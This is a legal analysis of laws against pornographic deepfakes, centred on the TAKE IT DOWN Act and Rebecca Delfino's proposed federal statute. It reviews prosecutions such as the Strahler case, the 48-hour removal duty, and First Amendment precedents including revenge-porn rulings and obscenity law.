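James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the Justice Department's press release of April 7, 2026, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he targeted at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. He made sexual videos of at least one woman and sent them to her co-workers. He told the women's mothers to send him nude photographs of themselves and threatened to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. He also posted obscene AI-generated images of boys from his community.

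On September 8, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Strahler to fifteen years in prison, according to Cole's (2026) *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* identifies the forgery charge as the offense against adults, which carries at most two years per count, so a single deepfake count cannot account for most of the sentence. The Act does not cover the images of children, because it leaves obscene depictions of child abuse to older laws. Neither Cole nor the Ohio broadcaster WHIO gives the sentence for each count.

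The forgery charge can also concern only the end of his campaign, because the Act took effect on May 19, 2025, and the FBI arrested Strahler in June. The US attorney, Dominick Gerace, credited "this new law" and called the sentence a warning to others, according to WHIO. The warning applies to people who also stalk their victims or make obscene images of children, but someone who does neither and faces one count of publishing a fake of an adult risks two years rather than fifteen.

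Strahler's case partly supports Delfino's argument for a federal crime. Ohio had no law specifically about deepfakes. According to Cole, local police charged him with misdemeanors in January 2025, but he kept harassing women after his release. They charged him again in April and turned the case over to the FBI in June, when more women came forward. It took a federal investigation to put him in prison, but one of the laws used was the federal stalking law, which Delfino thought too hard to use.

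Later cases have involved many more images. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* announced charges in Brooklyn in May 2026 against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. Prosecutors allege that they posted thousands of images and videos, and that their victims included celebrities, elected officials and people they knew. In June, the government seized the domain names of websites that published such fakes, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries* calls this the first seizure for a violation of the Act and credits French authorities with helping. The seizure required a judge to find probable cause that the domains were being used for the crime, but it did not require a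 conviction.

By July 2026, three prosecutions over sexual fakes had succeeded, all against men who had targeted several women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) takes this count from Court Watch, which doubted that the law would do as much about isolated abuse by former boyfriends, classmates or colleagues. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the doubt is reasonable because federal prosecutors have limited time and can more easily justify pursuing a man with hundreds of images than a man with one. They might never pursue a case like Othello's, which involves one video and one former girlfriend.

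### The 48-hour rule

The removal duty may therefore help Desdemona more than the criminal offense. She can send a website a signed written request that identifies the video, gives her contact details and states in good faith that she did not consent to its publication. The site must remove the video within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. She does not need to own the copyright, identify Othello or persuade the police to investigate. The proposed Act had no comparable provision. Strahler was sentenced fifteen months after his federal arrest, so a removal order that depended on a conviction would have come far too late for his victims.

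The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and to any that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not apply to e-mail or broadband providers. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice. The law extends this power to nonprofit organizations, which the commission does not usually regulate.

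Two legal questions remain open. The first is whether websites must remove digital forgeries or only real images, since the removal section refers to "intimate visual depictions" and never mentions forgeries. The Congressional Research Service sets out both sides, but the argument for including forgeries looks stronger, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The second is whether a site could use Section 230 as a defense. Section 230's exception for federal criminal law would not apply, since the commission's claim would be civil, and Congress did not state which law should prevail.

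The rule also gives sites an incentive to remove too much, because they are safe from liability if they take down a lawful image in good faith but risk a federal case if they leave up an unlawful one. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service object that the person who posted the image has no way to challenge its removal.

Websites had a year to prepare. The commission began enforcing the duty on May 19, 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act*. NCOSE, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the law and briefed the commission before the deadline, says in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the Act is being enforced. It cites domain seizures by the Justice Department, which show that prosecutors are using the criminal provisions but not that websites are meeting the 48-hour deadline.

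## Free-speech objections and how the article has been cited

A law against pornographic deepfakes punishes people for pictures they make or publish, so it has to survive the First Amendment. Delfino gives the subject less than two pages (pp. 925–26). She accepts that the government may not ban speech for being offensive, that the Supreme Court protected false speech in *United States v. Alvarez*, and that a deepfake may be parody or satire. She then offers five ways to address the problem: two in the text, one in a footnote, and two in her commentary on the draft statute.

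*Alvarez* leaves more room for a deepfake law than Delfino suggests. Xavier Alvarez lied at a public meeting about holding the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the statute that made his lie a crime. But the plurality opinion distinguished lies like his from falsehoods that do legally recognized harm, such as fraud and defamation. Othello's video looks more like defamation, since viewers will think Desdemona made pornography.

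*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), which Delfino does not cite in this section, is a more awkward precedent for her argument. *Hustler* had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Court held that Falwell, a public figure, could not win damages for emotional distress over a parody that nobody could reasonably take for fact. An obviously fake sex video of a politician might well get the same protection.

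### What courts said about revenge-porn laws

When Delfino's article appeared, the closest rulings were about state revenge-porn laws, though her First Amendment section doesn't discuss them. A court reviewing such a law first asks whether the speech it restricts falls into an unprotected category. If it does not, and the law targets speech for its content, the court normally applies strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law.

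Rebekah VanBuren of Vermont found nude pictures that another woman had sent privately to a man on Facebook, and she posted them from his account. The trial judge dismissed the charge, partly because the state had not shown that civil penalties would be less effective. A majority of the Vermont Supreme Court disagreed in *Vermont v. VanBuren* (2018) and upheld the law she was charged under, applying strict scrutiny.

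The Illinois Supreme Court decided *People v. Austin* (2019) two months before Delfino's article came out. Bethany Austin's fiancé had been exchanging messages with a neighbor, and the neighbor's nude photographs appeared on Austin's iPad through an account the couple shared. After the relationship ended, he told people that Austin was crazy and had stopped doing the chores. She responded with a letter giving her side and attached four of the photographs. The court upheld the state's law on sharing private sexual images over two dissents. It applied only intermediate scrutiny because guilt depended on how a person obtained and shared a private image, rather than on what it showed, and because the photographs were a purely private matter.

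Minnesota's highest court also upheld its state's law in *State v. Casillas* (2020), under strict scrutiny.

The Vermont and Illinois laws differ from Delfino's draft in ways that matter:

| | Vermont | Illinois | The proposed Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Reasonable expectation of privacy | Obtained in circumstances that showed it was to stay private | No requirement |
| Lack of consent | Knowledge | Knew or should have known | Knowledge or reckless disregard |
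| Purpose | Intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce | No requirement | No requirement |
| Standard the court applied | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny | Untested |

### Definition, public concern and recklessness

Delfino first answers free-speech objections with her narrow definition, which also excludes much parody because it covers only fakes that look authentic. But a narrow law can still be content-based. Pascale (2023), in *Deeply Dehumanizing, Degrading, and Violating*, argues that any deepfake law is content-based because the reason for it is that the images are false.

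The proposed Act could not easily escape strict scrutiny the way the Illinois law did, because Othello obtained nothing private. He took ordinary photographs with Desdemona's consent. The Illinois Supreme Court's other reason, that the public has no legitimate interest in such images, would still help with a fake of Desdemona, but less with a fake of a senator.

Under strict scrutiny, Delfino's criticism of civil suits would also become part of her constitutional argument. A legislature must use a less restrictive alternative if one would work as well, so a defendant could cite Wang's argument for tort law to claim that prison is unnecessary. The Vermont ruling suggests that this claim can fail even where victims have a right to sue.

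The public-concern exception is a stronger answer. The Vermont court cited a similar exception as one reason its law was narrow enough, and the Illinois court explained that speech on purely private matters gets less protection. The exception's wording could decide some cases, such as one in which a satirist publishes a realistic fake nude of a senator who campaigns against pornography. Under Delfino's draft, the test is whether the *distribution* touches on a matter of public concern, and the satirist could reasonably say that it does. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's test is whether what the image *depicts* is a matter of public concern, and the senator's imaginary body probably is not.

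Delfino's draft law may protect political satire better than the law Congress passed. The Congressional Research Service lists the latter's exceptions for good-faith reports to the police and for medical, scientific or educational purposes, none of which fits satire. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far*, argues more generally that the law's few exceptions are too narrow and that the law risks chilling speech.

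Delfino proposed a recklessness standard as a compromise with civil-liberties groups that wanted proof of an intent to harm. She cites no ruling showing that a court would accept this standard, and the state cases are mixed. Vermont's law required a specific intent to harm, harass or coerce the victim, which helped it survive in court. In April 2018 a Texas appeals court struck down that state's revenge-porn law, partly because the law applied regardless of the intent of the person who shared the image, but the state's highest criminal court reversed that decision in 2021.

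Illinois helps Delfino's case most, because its law required neither intent to harm nor actual knowledge that the victim had not consented. The Supreme Court has also since held, in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), that recklessness is enough to punish a true threat. The compromise therefore looks defensible, except that the Illinois law combined its low mental standard with a requirement that the image be private, and the proposed Act has nothing equivalent.

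### The comparison with privacy crimes

In footnote 281, Delfino argues that if criminal laws protecting medical and financial privacy are compatible with the First Amendment, a law against pornographic deepfakes should be too. The Illinois court made a similar comparison, reasoning that striking down the revenge-porn law would cast doubt on laws that protect medical records, biometric data and Social Security numbers.

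However, the Illinois case was about genuine photographs, and Delfino had already conceded that no individual's privacy is "clearly at stake" in a deepfake. She later put this more firmly in written evidence to the Maryland legislature, *Testimony of Professor Rebecca Delfino on Deepfakes* (2023), saying that "no one has a privacy concern at stake in a deepfake". She repeated the sentence in her 2024 testimony of the same title. If she is right, medical-records laws are a poor model, because they stop people from revealing true information.

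In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court held that a reasonable expectation of privacy was an element of the crime. The charge failed because the state had no evidence that the woman had such an expectation in pictures she had sent to someone else. Since prosecutors can lose on this point with real nude photographs, they can hardly rely on it in deepfake cases.

One of the statutes in Delfino's footnote suggests a better comparison. It punishes fraud involving identity documents and personal information, where the wrong is misusing someone's identity rather than exposing a secret. She doesn't develop the idea. Goodyear (2026) makes a similar proposal based on the right of publicity, which gives people some control over the use of their likeness. Goodyear argues that the right originally covered injuries to dignity, and that it could require websites to remove deepfakes on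 request without violating the First Amendment.

If the wrong is using someone's likeness in pornography without consent, it shouldn't matter much whether viewers are fooled. Pascale cites an experiment by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace that supports this view. One group considered deepfake pornography labeled as fake, and the other considered unlabeled deepfakes. The label had no significant effect on how harmful or blameworthy people thought the video was. The experiment measured public attitudes rather than harm to victims, but it suggests that mandatory labels would be a weak substitute for a ban.

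Moving from deception to consent creates a free-speech problem, though. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend new work, discusses the scholar Sobel's comparison of deepfakes to written sexual fantasies about real people. The First Amendment generally protects those fantasies, however disturbing, even though their subjects have not consented. A realistic video differs because it can persuade people that the event happened, but that distinction depends on deception again and is much weaker for a labeled fake. Delfino's argument has the same tension, because she explains the wrong mainly through consent while her definition of a deepfake depends on its appearing authentic.

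### Obscenity and altered images of children

Delfino's last suggestion is to define pornographic deepfakes as obscenity. Under *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test:

- the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning roughly an unhealthy interest in sex;
- it shows sexual conduct that the applicable law specifically defines, in a patently offensive way;
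- as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Delfino concludes that a law would probably survive if it kept within these limits, but her own draft does not keep within them. It never mentions community standards, offensiveness or artistic value, and it covers mere nudity. Pascale notes that in many places nudity alone is not obscene, so a fake that only removes a woman's clothes would usually fall outside the category. The obscenity argument therefore does not support Delfino's draft, although she offers obscenity as "another option" and does not claim that the draft takes it.

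Rewriting the draft to fit *Miller* would not help much either, because juries would have to decide case by case whether a video was obscene, and their answers could vary from town to town. More fundamentally, as the Vermont Supreme Court pointed out, obscenity law is meant to protect viewers from offensive material, while a revenge-porn law protects the person in the picture. Desdemona's injury has little to do with whether viewers find the video offensive, and it might be worse if they enjoy it.

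Pascale prefers to compare deepfakes with "morphed" child pornography, in which someone alters an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that only appeared to show children, because making them involved no real child. It did not rule on morphed images, but three federal appeals courts have since held that the First Amendment does not protect them. An adult deepfake likewise takes a real person's face from an ordinary photograph and harms that person through what viewers see.

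Still, courts give special weight to protecting children, and they are reluctant to recognize new categories of unprotected speech. Both the Vermont and Illinois courts declined to create one for revenge porn, even though the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that it was a strong candidate. *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the one appeals court decision that treated a morphed image as protected, may offer a more realistic route. The defendant had put his underage half-sister's face on a picture of adults having sex. The court still upheld his conviction, finding that the law survived strict scrutiny as applied to him.

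### Making a deepfake without sharing it

The proposed Act is most vulnerable where it punishes the creation of deepfakes. Waldstreicher (2021), in *Deeply Fake, Deeply Disturbing, Deeply Constitutional*, argues that the First Amendment probably protects making pornographic deepfakes. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) lends some support, because the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for possessing obscene material at home. Making a video isn't the same as possessing one, but a court might find the difference small if the maker never shows it to anybody.

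Defenders of a deepfake law can accept most of this. Desdemona's reputation suffers when other people see the video, so a law against publishing it would address most of the harm without banning private creation. Congress took this approach in 2025. But Pascale expects deepfakes to be difficult to prosecute at the distribution stage. Delfino could also reply that creating a deepfake is wrong in itself because it uses a woman's body or face sexually without her consent. That moral claim is reasonable, but she doesn't explain how it would overcome *Stanley*.

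### Challenges to the newer laws

James Strahler pleaded guilty, so his conviction is little evidence of whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provision is constitutional. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, defended the bill shortly before it passed by comparing it with existing restrictions on child sexual abuse material, obscenity and speech that is integral to a crime. The obscenity comparison has the problems already described. The comparison with speech integral to a crime works when someone uses a deepfake for stalking or extortion, as Strahler did. It is circular when someone only posts a deepfake, because the posting is a crime only under the law whose validity is in question.

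The Act still looks safer from a free-speech challenge than Delfino's draft, because its narrower scope and its harm requirement for adult victims bring it closer to the Vermont law that survived. However, the state courts relied partly on the protection of privacy, which is harder to invoke here because a fake reveals nothing private.

Laws against election deepfakes have done badly in court. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that Judge John Mendez ruled against California's Assembly Bill 2655, which covered election deepfakes on online platforms. The plaintiffs had argued that the law would chill political speech and conflicted with Section 230. The ruling is a weak guide to sexual deepfakes, because political speech gets the strongest First Amendment protection and a video like Othello's has no comparable claim to it.

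### How later writers have used the article

Pascale, who wrote as a law student at Syracuse University, cites Delfino in at least eight footnotes, for several purposes. For basic facts, Pascale cites pages 890–91, which describe deepfakes as the latest kind of sex cybercrime. Wang, who prefers tort law to a new crime, also cites the opening pages (889–91).

In other footnotes, Pascale cites pages 896–98 of Delfino's article to explain why revenge-porn laws apply poorly to deepfakes. One reason is that a fake does not expose real details of anyone's intimate life. Delfino's concession of this point weakens her comparison with privacy crimes, but Pascale, who also supports a federal ban, uses it to show the gap in existing law.

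Pascale also draws on Delfino's discussion of how to write a statute. She cites Delfino on the civil-liberties groups' position (p. 932) to explain why Virginia requires an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. She then cites Delfino's criticism of intent requirements in revenge-porn laws (p. 921) to argue that Virginia's is hard to prove and misses the point. But her own recommendations use the federal law on morphed child images as a guide, rather than Delfino's proposed Act. She also disagrees with Delfino about obscenity, without naming her, when she says that legislatures cannot use it as a basis for regulating pornographic deepfakes as a class.

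The article has also reached readers outside American law reviews. It has been translated into Russian, and Delfino presented its arguments in statements to the Maryland General Assembly in February 2023 and February 2024. She wrote both statements herself and reused some of the article's wording, so they are evidence of how her views developed rather than of her influence on others.

In 2019 Delfino argued that waiting for the states would take too long (p. 927). By 2023 Congress still had not acted, and Delfino told Maryland's legislators that criminalizing deepfakes under state law "would be a good start". But she called the First Amendment "a significant challenge", said that any bill would need word-by-word analysis, and argued for a task force of experts. She also listed legitimate uses of the technology, such as museum tours led by historical figures and video calls that match a speaker's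 lips to a translation.

In a 2024 statement, Delfino wrote that "states must act to protect victims" and called criminalization "absolutely critical". The statement leaves out the task force, the list of legitimate uses and the First Amendment.
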